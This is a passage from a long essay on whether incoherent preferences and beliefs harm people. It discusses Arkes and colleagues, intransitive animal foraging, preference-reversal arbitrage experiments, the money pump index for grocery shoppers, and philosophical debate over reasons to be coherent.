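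Arkes and colleagues argue that coherence is neither sufficient nor always necessary for good judgment. Few defenders of Dutch book arguments would dispute the first claim. For the second, Arkes and colleagues argue that useful rules can lead to incoherent choices, that checking for consistency can take too much computation, and that conflicting goals can make consistency impossible. They also say there is little evidence that incoherence harms people.

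### The last apple

Their simplest example of a useful rule comes from the economist Amartya Sen. At a dinner party, a fruit basket reaches Mr. Polite with one apple left. He wants it but takes nothing because it is the last one. If there had been two, he would have taken one. This breaks a principle economists call Property Alpha, which says that if you would choose something from a long menu, you should also choose it from any shorter menu that includes it.

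Mr. Polite could obey Property Alpha only by taking the last apple or by refusing an apple when there are plenty. Arkes and colleagues point out that he may be following a single rule, such as taking the last piece of food only when everyone else has had some. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking beyond them, for example at the person's goals or values.

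### The hungry animal

Arkes and colleagues also discuss an example in which an animal's best choices form a cycle. It comes from a mathematical model by Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*. An animal is trying to survive the winter. It can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one unit in each period, and dies if it runs out. In each period it looks for food in one of the available patches, and if it finds food it gains two units. Arkes and colleagues give these figures, from which the last column follows:

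| Patch | Chance of food per period | Chance of being killed per period | Average change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.1 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.5 |

When the animal has 25 units of reserves, its best choice is B if only A and B are available, C if only B and C are available, and A if only A and C are available. The same cycle occurs at any level of reserves between 15 and 38.

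C is better than B because it offers more food at the same risk. The other two comparisons depend on what the animal can do after a run of bad luck. Patch A is safe, but an animal that feeds there gains nothing on average, so its reserves will eventually fall dangerously low. If it can then go to C, it needs only about 20 periods to gain back 10 units, so it can feed in A until it gets hungry. If it can only go to B, it needs about 100 periods and may starve first, so it has to feed in B until its reserves are nearly full.

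The cycle depends on which patches remain available later. Houston and colleagues say that an option the animal isn't using can act as insurance against bad luck. If the animal has to choose one patch for the whole winter, the cycle disappears, because it should then rank C above B and B above A. On these figures, an animal that starts with full reserves and stays in A would starve after about 1,600 periods on average, while in B it would survive for tens of thousands.

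The animal's best choice does depend on how hungry it is, as Arkes and colleagues emphasize, but hunger doesn't explain the cycle, because the animal can have 25 units in all three comparisons. The comparisons differ in the options it will have later, so the recruiter couldn't exploit the animal as he exploited Ruth. If he offered it A in exchange for C, it should refuse, because the trade would take away its insurance.

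BioEd Online's *why irrational choices can be rational* describes a 2014 model in which McNamara, Trimmer and Houston found similar cycles when foods may appear or vanish in the future. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty explains that an animal in this position is really deciding whether to spend time eating one food or keep looking, not choosing between two foods. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares this to a developer who renovates one house at a time. Some houses take longer than others, so which one she should buy can depend on what else is for sale.

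People's careers can work this way too. A cellist with some savings might prefer playing to working at a law firm, as long as the firm would take her back when her money ran low. If her only other option were teaching, which pays barely more than playing, she might have to teach most of the time. If she finds law and teaching equally dull, she will prefer law because it pays better.

### Describing the options fully

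The usual reply is that these choices only seem incoherent because the options aren't fully described. Taking the last apple leaves someone else without one, so it is a different option from taking one of two. Mr. Polite can consistently rank taking one of two apples above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. Similarly, "patch A, with C to fall back on" is a different option from "patch A, with B to fall back on".

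*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* applies a similar idea to experiments. Animals have to learn by experience what each option offers, and that experience can change their condition, for example by leaving them better fed. When that happens, their choices in different experiments aren't comparable.

But if any redescription is allowed, coherence rules out nothing. Ruth's preferences among law, the orchestra and teaching form a cycle, but someone could count "law instead of the orchestra" and "law instead of teaching" as different outcomes, and do the same for the other two jobs. Each of the six resulting outcomes would appear in only one of her three preferences, so those preferences couldn't form a cycle. The same trick would make any choices coherent, and Ruth would still lose $3 to the recruiter.

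Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This prevents us from making any set of choices look consistent by redescribing the outcomes. But someone then has to judge which differences it is rational to care about, because the formal rules don't settle that. Sen was therefore right that choices alone can't show whether a person is consistent.

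Some excuses are still better than others. If Mr. Polite cares about leaving food for others, he should also leave the last pear, and he should take the last apple if everyone else has refused it. We can check whether he does. If Ruth says that law is a different job when the alternative is teaching, she should be able to say what the difference is and why it matters to her. If she can't, redescribing the job has only hidden the cycle in her preferences.

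Suppose Ruth joins the firm and finds that at the office she would rather spend a spare hour on a contract than on the cello, but at home she would rather play. Her preferences needn't be incoherent, because helping colleagues with a deadline isn't the same as reading a contract alone in her kitchen, and she can reasonably care about the difference.

But suppose a client invites her to dinner on Saturday. She accepts from the office, cancels from home, and accepts again the next morning. She would probably agree that her location shouldn't settle the matter. She can't defend herself by describing the dinner more fully, because the dinner is the same each time and only her attention has shifted from one want to another.

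### Too much to check

Even if Ruth wanted all her beliefs to be consistent, she couldn't check them. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each. Those 3,000 beliefs form 4,498,500 pairs. Checking them at one second per pair would take about 156 eight-hour days, and twice as many beliefs would take about four times as long.

Checking pairs wouldn't be enough either. Any two of the preferences in Ruth's cycle are compatible, and the inconsistency appears only with all three. With 3,000 beliefs there are about 4.5 billion groups of three, which would take more than 400 years to check at the same speed. Arkes and colleagues add that the problem is also intractable for networks of beliefs held with different probabilities, even if an approximate answer would do.

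A person could limit the check to the beliefs that matter for a particular decision. Arkes and colleagues reply that she would first have to find out which ones those are, and that even 60 beliefs make 1,770 pairs. But checking those at one second each takes about half an hour, which isn't long for an important decision. People also often notice an inconsistency without looking for it, because someone points it out or they lose money. The argument shows that nobody can be required to make all their beliefs consistent, but it doesn't excuse Ruth from dealing with a conflict among three jobs once she has noticed it.

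### Goals that conflict

Arkes and colleagues also argue that a person with several goals can't always be consistent about all of them. They describe a physician, Merenstein, who explained the benefits and harms of a prostate cancer test to a patient. There was no evidence that early detection saved lives, and the patient decided against the test. He later died of prostate cancer, his family sued, and the court held Merenstein's residency programme liable for $1 million. After that, Merenstein recommended the test to every male patient. To protect himself from lawsuits, he had to stop doing what he thought best for his patients.

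This is a real conflict, but it isn't the kind of incoherence that makes someone vulnerable to a money pump. A doctor who always puts avoiding lawsuits first may be a worse doctor, but his preferences can still form an orderly ranking, as Ruth's did when she ranked the jobs by total points.

Conflicting goals lead to incoherence only when a person combines them in certain ways, as Ruth did when she counted how many goals favoured each job. Careful people may do this too. Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of 'Is a Better Theory Than'*, argues that someone who judges scientific theories by several independent criteria can, under certain conditions, find A better than B and B better than C, but not A better than C.

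Arkes and colleagues think coherence can be valuable. Males of one fish species watch their rivals fight. If a male sees one rival beat a second, and the second beat a third, he can infer that the first would beat the third, and avoid a dangerous fight. Arkes and colleagues value this transitive reasoning because it helps the fish survive.

### Trading coherence for accuracy

In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the philosopher David Thorstad explains why people with limited time might do better by being less coherent. He compares two ways to buy a car. In *lexicographic choice*, the buyer compares the cars on the most important feature and considers the next feature only to break a tie. This method never produces a cycle of preferences, but if price comes first, the buyer will choose a very unsafe car over a much safer one to save a dollar.

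In *semilexicographic choice*, the buyer ignores small differences and moves on to the next feature. Suppose Ruth ignores price differences of less than $1,000 and safety differences of up to one star, and has to choose among these cars:

| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

Suppose a car buyer picks the safer car when prices are close and the cheaper car otherwise. She picks A over B, which costs $400 less, and B over C, which costs $800 less than B. But she picks C over A, because A costs $1,200 more. Her choices form a cycle. Thorstad still thinks this is a better way to buy cars, because she at least considers safety when prices are close.

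With three cars and two features, Ruth could compare everything at once and avoid the cycle. Thorstad answers that people often can't consider all the information they have, so they need rules for when to stop. He makes the same point about judgments of fact. Suppose a woman judges which of two cities is larger by looking at clues, such as whether each has an airport. She stops as soon as one city is two clues ahead. Thorstad shows that with three cities her conclusions can form a cycle, with each city judged larger than the next and the last judged larger than the first. At least one of these judgments must be false. In his example, checking all five clues would have given her a consistent ranking, but that takes more effort. Stopping when one city is two clues ahead is also probably more accurate than relying on the first clue that distinguishes them.

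Habits create the same problem. Suppose Ruth carefully compares two cereals, chooses the muesli over the granola, and then buys it every week without thinking. Over time, the muesli boxes get smaller and more expensive. One week she buys the muesli even though the granola is ten cents cheaper than usual. The next week she happens to reconsider, and buys the granola even though the muesli is ten cents cheaper than usual. Judged by her choices, she strictly preferred the muesli one week and the granola the next, although only the discounts had changed between the two weeks.

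Thorstad rejects the possible defence that Ruth just changed her mind, because her tastes haven't changed and she has learned nothing new about the cereals. She has only thought about the question again. She could avoid the inconsistency by using one quick rule every week, such as buying the cereal of higher quality, but then she would go on buying the muesli however small the boxes got, and so would make worse choices.

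Thorstad claims only that this trade-off is common. His examples show how it arises, but he doesn't measure how often, and he says measuring that over a lifetime of decisions might be impossible. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 environments in which at least 90% of comparisons met conditions under which a simple lexicographic rule gives the same answer as weighing all the clues. If that is typical, people can often save effort without losing accuracy or coherence.

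### Getting closer to coherence

Even if nobody can be fully coherent, it might be better to be closer to coherent. The philosophers Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona defend this idea for degrees of belief, and Thorstad discusses their results. If a person's probabilities are incoherent, moving them in a straight line toward the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate, whatever turns out to be true.

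Ruth was 60% sure it would rain and 60% sure it wouldn't. A common way to measure inaccuracy is to take the gap between each probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), square the gaps and add them up. If it rains, her gaps are 0.4 and 0.6, and their squares add up to 0.52. If it stays dry, the total is the same.

| Sure of rain | Sure of no rain | Inaccuracy, rain or dry | Loss to the bookmaker on $10 bets |
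|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 | $2 |
| 55% | 55% | 0.505 | $1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | $0 |

Ruth gains from every step toward coherence, even if she never becomes fully coherent. The same is true of the person who was 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1% sure that it doesn't. Reducing each probability by 0.45 percentage points would make her slightly more accurate, so the example doesn't show that her incoherence helped her.

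The result shows only that Ruth will do better than she did before, not that 50% is the right answer. If the sky is black, she would learn more by looking out of the window than by making her beliefs coherent. Someone who looks and is then 80% sure of rain and 30% sure of no rain is incoherent, but if it rains, her inaccuracy is only 0.13.

Thorstad accepts the result and argues that it is compatible with his own. Staffel and De Bona compare finished sets of beliefs, whereas he compares ways of forming them. If Ruth could correct her beliefs without giving anything up, she should. But if she can make them more coherent only by using a cruder method, they may end up less accurate.

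The two results therefore apply to different conflicts. Staffel and De Bona's result applies to Ruth's divided opinion about the rain, which she puts at 70% based on the clouds and 40% based on the forecast's record. Once she notices the conflict, she can settle on one probability in a few seconds, so she has little excuse not to. Thorstad's argument applies to her habits and quick comparisons, such as the muesli and the cars, where the inconsistency comes from a method that saves her time.

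Her conflict between law and music fits neither case. She has only three jobs to compare and has thought about them for months, so a lack of time doesn't explain it. And since her concerns for income and art aren't estimates of a fact, greater coherence wouldn't make them more accurate. If her preferences form a cycle, she can remove it by reversing any one of the three. Reversing her preference for law over the orchestra would put the orchestra first, reversing orchestra over teaching would put teaching first, and reversing teaching over law would put law first. All three changes would make her equally coherent but lead to different careers.

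## Whether incoherent people lose money or welfare

Ruth could remove her cycle in three ways, each leading to a different career, so she has some reason to leave it alone unless it makes her worse off. Gustafsson's argument doesn't require that it does. But many researchers assume that incoherence makes people worse off, and Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence of this.

Arkes and colleagues searched for articles that discuss money pumps or Dutch books together with transitivity, and found 107. None demonstrated that someone had continually exploited a person through circular choices among three or more options. They also found 200 publications on people whose preference between two options changes when a third appears, and none showed any costs. Hundreds of experiments have found that people choose differently when the experimenter rewords the same facts, but the only costs Arkes and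 colleagues found there were indirect. In some negotiation exercises for business students, the number of deals a student closed could affect their course grade.

Arkes and colleagues then wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers, asking for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. In that experiment, people placed imaginary bets that broke the rule that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Someone who breaks it might bet on "rain and late trains" when he could have bet on "rain" for the same prize. His bet wins only on days when the other bet would also have won, so he gives up part of his chance of winning for nothing, even without a bookmaker to exploit him. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar in 1983 with real payoffs.

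Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence that incoherence harms people does not show that it is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or they may have tested for it, found nothing and failed to get the result published.

### Two bets and a price

Economists have made people pay for one kind of incoherence, the *preference reversal*, in which a person chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. Lichtenstein and Slovic used this pair of bets in a well-known experiment in 1971:

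| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 35 in 36, to win $4 | 1 in 36, to lose $1 | +$3.86 |
| $ bet | 11 in 36, to win $16 | 25 in 36, to lose $1.50 | +$3.85 |

Many people preferred to play the P bet, which they would almost certainly win, but put a higher price on the $ bet, which has the bigger prize.

Suppose Ruth is one of them, and values the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $5. An experimenter can then make money from her in three steps:

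1. He sells her the $ bet for $5.
2. He offers her the P bet in exchange for it, and she accepts because she would rather play the P bet.
3. He buys the P bet from her for $3.

She has no bets left and is $2 poorer. This is *arbitrage*, trading with someone to profit from the inconsistency in their choices.

Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles about preference reversals or the rule they break, and only four of them reported experiments that made people pay for reversing. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien ran the earliest, in 1985, and Chu and Chu followed in 1990. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, reported the third, and Cherry and Shogren published the last in 2007. Arkes and colleagues summarize the results as follows:

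| Experiment | Effect of arbitrage |
|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien | Reversals were already uncommon and stayed about as frequent, but the average loss from each fell by 39% |
| Chu and Chu, at most two arbitrage transactions | Reversals fell from 39 to 5 |
| Chu and Chu, no limit on transactions | Reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions |
| Cherry and colleagues | The reversal rate fell from 33% to about half that after three rounds, and below 5% after nine |
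| Cherry and Shogren | After three rounds, only 2 of 54 people still reversed |

So incoherent people can lose real money when someone sets out to take it, but most of them soon stop losing it. To stop, Ruth could start choosing the $ bet, which would change her preference, or lower her price for it, which would change only her answer to one question. Cherry and colleagues found that people lowered their prices for the riskier bets and "do not change their preference ordering".

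This fits an earlier finding. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* that people reverse mainly because they overprice bets with a small chance of a large prize, and that intransitive preferences can't adequately explain the pattern. They think people give the size of the prize more weight when they state a price than when they choose. Ruth's preferences between the bets may have been transitive all along, and her $5 may have been a bad estimate.

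It may be possible to eliminate preference reversals without taking anyone's money. In *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal* (2015), Kim and Hoffman let people watch the bets being played before they chose and set prices, and reported that this removed the reversals. Cherry and Shogren got a similar effect by using made-up examples to explain money pumps to people.

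### Why the laboratory may mislead

*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes how Chu and Chu's subjects, having learned to avoid preference reversals in one set of bets, also avoided them in new bets. Cherry and colleagues' subjects applied what they had learned even to imaginary bets for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear.

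Still, Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from this about ordinary markets. In the laboratory, a person loses money minutes after making an inconsistent choice and can see why. They say that outside the laboratory, people usually meet open money pumping only in confidence tricks, which they probably avoid by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail. Ruth could protect herself from the recruiter in the same way without changing her preferences.

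Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets in which nobody traded against the participants to profit from their inconsistencies. With practice, people narrowed the gap between the price they would accept for an item and the lower price they would pay for it, but they reversed their preferences no less often.

A person learns from a market only about mistakes that cost her money. Suppose Ruth bids $8 for a bet that is worth $5 to her, in an auction where the winner pays the highest losing bid. If someone else bids $10, she doesn't get the bet and loses nothing. If the highest losing bid is $4, she gets the bet for less than it is worth to her. She overpays only if the highest losing bid is between $5 and $8. So a market could leave many people's mistakes uncorrected and still correct those of the people whose bids set the price. Loomes and colleagues tested that narrower idea too, and the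 reversals persisted among those people.

In 1996, Cox and Grether found that reversals became less common over five rounds of an auction. Loomes and colleagues suspect that the participants were partly copying prices from earlier rounds. This would have lowered their valuations of the $ bet most, because people are less sure what a long shot is worth. Someone who copies the market price may look more coherent without learning anything about what she wants.

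### What inconsistent shoppers could lose

Supermarkets don't run money pumps on their customers, but economists can calculate how much money one would take from them. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, by Echenique, Lee and Shum, proposes an index of this amount.

Suppose coffee costs $1 a packet and ice cream $2 a tub in January, and the prices are swapped in February. In January, Ruth buys one packet of coffee and two tubs of ice cream. In February, she buys two packets and one tub.

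| | Cost at January prices | Cost at February prices |
|---|---|---|
| January basket | $5 (bought) | $4 |
| February basket | $4 | $5 (bought) |

In both January and February, Ruth could have bought the other month's basket and had a dollar left over. So she seemed to prefer the January basket in January and the February basket in February. If her tastes didn't change, these choices are inconsistent.

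A trader who knew her plans could profit from them. Suppose he starts with a January basket. In January he sells it to her for $5 and buys a February basket for $4. In February he sells her that one for $5 and buys another January basket for $4. He has made $2 and has the same stock as before.

The *money pump index* is the trader's profit divided by what the shopper spent. For a circle of purchases x¹, x², …, xⁿ made at prices p¹, p², …, pⁿ, it is

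(p¹·(x¹ − x²) + p²·(x² − x³) + … + pⁿ·(xⁿ − x¹)) / (p¹·x¹ + p²·x² + … + pⁿ·xⁿ)

where p·x means the cost of basket x at prices p. In Ruth's case, this is ($1 + $1) / ($5 + $5), or 20%.

Echenique and colleagues calculated the index for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They divided the two years into 26 four-week periods and compared each household's food purchases across them. In 395 households, at least one pair of periods conflicted like Ruth's January and February. When they also searched for circles of three or four periods, they found only one more inconsistent household, for a total of 396.

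The inconsistencies were small. The index averaged about 6%, or $12.80 of the average $213 in monthly food spending, and it measures the loss only as a share of spending in the periods that conflict. The median household had two conflicting pairs of periods out of a possible 325, so if it spent about the same amount in each period, its total loss would have been under 1% of two years' food spending. No household actually lost this money to a trader, whom Echenique and colleagues describe as fictional.

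Even these small inconsistencies may not be real. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but customers with coupons sometimes paid less. About 14% of purchases weren't at the shelf price. The researchers tested whether price errors that varied as much as the coupon discounts could make consistent shoppers look inconsistent. Such errors were large enough to explain every inconsistency, so the researchers couldn't reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent. They had to assume errors only one fifth as large to reject this explanation in about 5% of cases.

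Passing the test doesn't show that a household was consistent. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that the test rejects the hypothesis of consistency less often than it should. They also simulated shoppers who divided their budgets at random, and found that only three or four out of 494 would have failed the test. A household without settled preferences could therefore easily pass.

### Overpaying without a trader

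A fictional trader can't make anyone poorer, but Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, show that a measure related to the index captures a loss that the shopper suffers anyway. They calculate the most that a trader could make from her whole record of purchases, while Echenique and colleagues average over separate circles. They prove that this total equals the least she could have overpaid, meaning that for any ordinary set of tastes that stays the same over time, she could have got the same total satisfaction for at least that much less money.

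In Ruth's case, the amount is the same $2. If she had bought the February basket in January and the January basket in February, she would have had the same coffee and ice cream over the two months for $8 instead of $10. This is the kind of waste Yudkowsky described in his hospital example, and it can occur without anyone exploiting her.

Lanier and colleagues also show that a trader who knew only how often each set of prices occurs and how often the shopper buys each basket could, in the long run, make as much per period as one who foresaw every purchase. A seller with good records could perhaps learn these frequencies, which makes the trader a little more realistic.

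Lanier and colleagues' measure can count a loss as a sign of incoherence when the loss has another cause. Suppose Ruth buys one bag of coffee for $5 in a month when she has almost no money. The next month she gets paid and buys three bags at $10 each. Her preferences are coherent, since she prefers more coffee to less and bought what she could afford. But she spent $35 on four bags, and she would have spent $25 if she had bought three in the first month and one in the second. The measure counts the $10 difference as a money pump. Lanier and colleagues say their test is stricter than the usual test of consistency because it covers more ways to profit from a shopper. Ruth lost the $10 because she couldn't borrow, and making her preferences more consistent wouldn't have helped.

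To save the $2 by swapping the two baskets, Ruth would also have to know in January what coffee will cost in February, and be willing to eat her ice cream in a different month. If the food would spoil or her freezer is small, she might reasonably prefer to pay the $2.

### Are consistent people richer?

If incoherence costs people money, we might expect incoherent people to have less savings. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues looked for this link using an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands.

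Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts. In one round, for example, she might choose 60 points in the first account, 90 in the second, or any mixture on the straight line between these. The computer then picked one account at random, and she kept only the points in it. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid her 25 euro cents for each point she had kept in that round.

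The researchers scored each person's consistency from 0 to 1, based on how far they would have to shrink her budgets to remove the inconsistencies in her choices. The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. People with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, and younger people were more consistent than older ones. Echenique and colleagues had found much the same among the grocery shoppers, with larger inconsistencies in older, poorer and less educated households.

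Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth in the 517 households for which they had the necessary data, using the score of the person who managed the household's finances. After they controlled for income, education, occupation, age and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more household wealth. The figure ranged from 15% to 19% across different versions of the analysis, and it hardly changed when they also controlled for income in earlier years.

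Choi and colleagues think consistency in the experiment reflects a decision-making ability that also affects people's wealth. To rule out other explanations, they controlled for more facts about each household, and the link between consistency and wealth didn't change much. But they didn't test whether making people more consistent makes them richer. People who manage more money may get more practice at such decisions, or people who are careful with an online experiment may also be careful with their savings.

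Even if Choi and colleagues are right, consistency is a *sign* of the ability that makes people richer. If someone coached Ruth to give consistent answers in the experiment, her score would go up, but she might manage her money no better. To benefit, she would have to improve whatever the score reflects.

A high score doesn't always reflect good decisions either. Suppose someone puts all her points in the first account every time. In the round above, she has an even chance of 60 points when she could have had an even chance of 90. This is foolish, but she gets a perfect score because her choices fit the preferences of someone who cares only about the first account. Twenty-nine people in the experiment always or almost always chose the same end of the line. Choi and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient for good decisions, and they report a second score that penalizes this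 kind of play.

Chen, Lanier and Quah prove in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* that no consistency score can both respond smoothly to small changes in people's choices and give a perfect result only to perfectly consistent choices. They add that many standard scores are nearly accurate, in a sense they define, so this limit probably matters little for the comparison with wealth.

### When inconsistent people earn more

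Inconsistent people had substantially higher expected payoffs in one experiment, according to an excerpt quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Beware Consistency*. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, gave each of 881 people 40 choices between payments at different times and 32 choices between risky payments. Most people were inconsistent about time, and most violated Expected Utility Theory. The difference in payoffs remained after the researchers controlled for how much risk each person took and for social and economic differences.

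The study's explanation is that most of the consistent people were consistently impatient or consistently afraid of risk. Suppose that Ruth always takes $50 today over $60 next month. She is consistent and always gets $50, while someone who sometimes waits is inconsistent but gets more on average. A person who always waited would also be consistent and would get the most, so inconsistency is more profitable only than the kinds of consistency that were common in the experiment.

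Expected payoffs aren't the same as welfare, either. If Ruth has rent due on Friday, $50 today may well be worth more to her than $60 next month. Someone who takes a smaller payment because it is certain may also be getting what she wants. Berg and colleagues measured people's expected earnings, which are the right measure of success only for someone who cares about nothing else.

These results can be reconciled with the Dutch ones because the studies made different comparisons. Choi and colleagues measured how consistently people divided points between accounts and compared this with the wealth those people had built up over many years. Berg and colleagues measured consistency in other tasks and compared it with payoffs from the same tasks. Neither result shows whether a person would do better by becoming more consistent, because that depends on what she became consistent about.

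Arkes and colleagues also cite some data for their point about coherent but inaccurate beliefs, from a study of 125 academics, nearly all economists. The researchers asked them how common prostate cancer was, how often a screening test for it was right, and how likely someone with a positive result was to have the cancer. They then checked whether each person's answers were consistent by the laws of probability, and whether they agreed with the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

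### Paying for plans that we don't keep

People also conflict with themselves over time. On Sunday Ruth plans to practise for two hours on Monday, and on Monday she puts it off until Tuesday. Economists call this *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is about to happen. It differs from an ordinary change of mind because Ruth could have predicted it.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, followed people over several sessions to find out how common this is. Participants chose between payments at different times, as in most earlier experiments, and also chose when to do some tedious work. They showed very little inconsistency over money and considerably more over work. That makes sense, because people can receive $20 on Monday and spend it later, but they have to do Monday's work on Monday. Experiments with money may therefore miss much of the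 conflict that people like Ruth experience, since hers is about how to spend her days.

The best-known field evidence comes from health clubs. In 2006, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier published a study of the contract choices and attendance of 7,752 members of three American clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit, though they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the leading explanation is that people are overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency, and so sign up expecting to go more often than they do.

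The club really receives the money, unlike the trader in the supermarket example. The members' loss also looks like the kind that a Dutch book describes, since they could have made the same visits for less. But they lost the money by wrongly predicting their own behavior, not through a series of trades, and their preferences needn't form a cycle. Some may also have chosen the flat fee to encourage themselves to go, knowing that they were lazy. Once Ruth has paid it, for example, another visit costs her nothing. For these members, part of the extra $7 a visit paid for a plan, much like the ones that protected the self-torturer, and was wasted only if the plan didn't work.

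### Whether competition protects people

If exploiting inconsistent people is profitable, we might expect businesses to specialize in it. Economists disagree about whether arbitrage would then drive inconsistent people out of the market. Echenique and colleagues mention this debate without taking a side.

David Laibson and Leeat Yariv argued in 2007 that competition protects inconsistent people. Suppose the recruiter makes $3 by taking Ruth around her cycle from law back to law. A rival could offer her the same three swaps for $2 in all, and she would prefer his lower price. Recruiters would keep undercutting one another until they charged her nothing, and then they would have no reason to offer the swaps. On this argument, Ruth is at risk mainly when only one recruiter can trade with her, because the others don't know about her or can't offer the same jobs.

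The argument helps explain why Arkes and colleagues found no one who had been continually exploited. But competition doesn't prevent every loss. The health club members could have bought cheaper passes from the same club, but they turned them down because they misjudged how often they would go. A rival club could undercut the monthly fee, but it would have a harder time persuading a new member that she won't come. Competition also doesn't stop Ruth from forfeiting a deposit on a flat near the firm during her music weeks. The landlord isn't exploiting her cycle, since he would also keep the deposit of a tenant with orderly preferences who broke the same agreement.

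### What would settle it for conflicted people

None of these studies asked people whether they felt torn. Most measured inconsistent bets or purchases, which may have little to do with inner conflict.

Seror (2024), in *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, gives some reason to think that inconsistent choices come from distorted perception. He reanalysed the Dutch experiment and the supermarket data, assuming that people see their options in a distorted way. They might give too much weight to whatever stands out, or fail to pay attention and stay close to a default. For each person, he estimated the distortion that, when corrected, would make her choices most consistent. These corrections removed more than 99% of the inconsistency in both sets of data.

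Because Seror chose the corrections to make people look consistent, some of this success may come from the method. He checked that random choices would still have been inconsistent about as often after the correction as before, so he hadn't just made the test easier to pass. If he is right, most people in these studies misperceived prices or prizes, and presenting their options more clearly could have helped them. That wouldn't help Ruth much, because she sees the salary and the cello clearly enough.

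A better study would measure inner conflict and incoherence separately in the same people. Researchers could ask people who face a real choice, say between two careers, how torn they feel. They could then offer them the same pairs of options several times, in different orders and with small bonuses, to distinguish cycles from gaps and from changes of mind. This would produce four groups:

| | Coherent | Incoherent |
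|---|---|---|
| Torn | Ruth when she ranks the jobs by total points | Ruth when she counts which job wins on more concerns |
| Not torn | Someone with one clear aim | The coffee drinker who can't taste one lump of sugar |

If incoherent people did worse than coherent ones, both among people who are torn and among those who are not, that would be evidence that incoherence itself makes people worse off. If torn people did worse whether or not they were coherent, the problem would be the conflict, or perhaps the difficult circumstances that produced it, and money pumps would explain little of the harm.

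The researchers would also need to follow people for years and look at losses that matter whatever the person ends up wanting, such as forfeited deposits, fees for abandoned courses and penalties for breaking contracts. When Ruth loses a deposit, she has less money for a cello and for everything else. Her salary wouldn't be as good a measure, because she would earn less as a musician even if she chose music for good reasons and never regretted it. Time spent deciding is also ambiguous, since a month's delay could make her lose the job or save her from a mistake.

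To find out whether becoming coherent helps, researchers would have to help a randomly chosen group of people settle their preferences and leave the others alone. Otherwise they would face the same difficulty as Choi and colleagues, because people who can settle their preferences without help may differ in other ways from people who can't. They would also have to decide whom to ask about the result. Suppose Ruth gets the help, chooses law, and says five years later that she is glad. Law may have suited her better from the start, or the help may have changed what she wanted, and she would give the same answer either way.

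## Whether a conflicted person has reason to become coherent

Suppose Ruth never meets the recruiter and never forfeits a deposit. She still has her cycle among the three jobs, and Gustafsson has convinced her that it is irrational, but she can ask why she should do anything about it. Way (2022), in a review of *Fitting Things Together*, describes a long tradition of thinking that people can ask why they should be moral but not why they should be coherent. Niko Kolodny did ask why we should be coherent, in "Why Be Rational?" (2005), and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

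### Whether coherence is a reason in itself

*Structural Rationality*, by Kiesewetter and Worsnip, distinguishes two senses of "rational". A person is *substantively* rational when she responds well to her reasons, and *structurally* rational when her attitudes fit together. A man who bets his life savings on a horse may still be structurally rational. Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate, has beliefs that clash. People who disagree about which belief he should drop can still agree that he shouldn't hold both. Kiesewetter and Worsnip count cyclic preferences as a clash of this kind.

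Kolodny's challenge is about what a person considers when she makes up her mind. When Ruth wonders whether teaching would be better than law, she thinks about pupils, hours and pay. Whether preferring law would fit better with her other preferences doesn't make either job better or worse. Similarly, if someone offered her $100 to believe that it was raining, the money might make the belief profitable but wouldn't be evidence of rain. Kolodny also thought it fetishistic to pursue coherence for its own sake.

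Kolodny argued that people feel they must be coherent because they believe they have conclusive reason to do or think something. This works well for someone who believes that she ought to practise but doesn't intend to. It works less well for Ruth's cycle, since she may not believe that she has conclusive reason to prefer any one job to another. Kolodny later treated the two cases differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality*, he accepted a requirement not to go against one's own judgment of what one ought to do, but rejected requirements of formal coherence as such.

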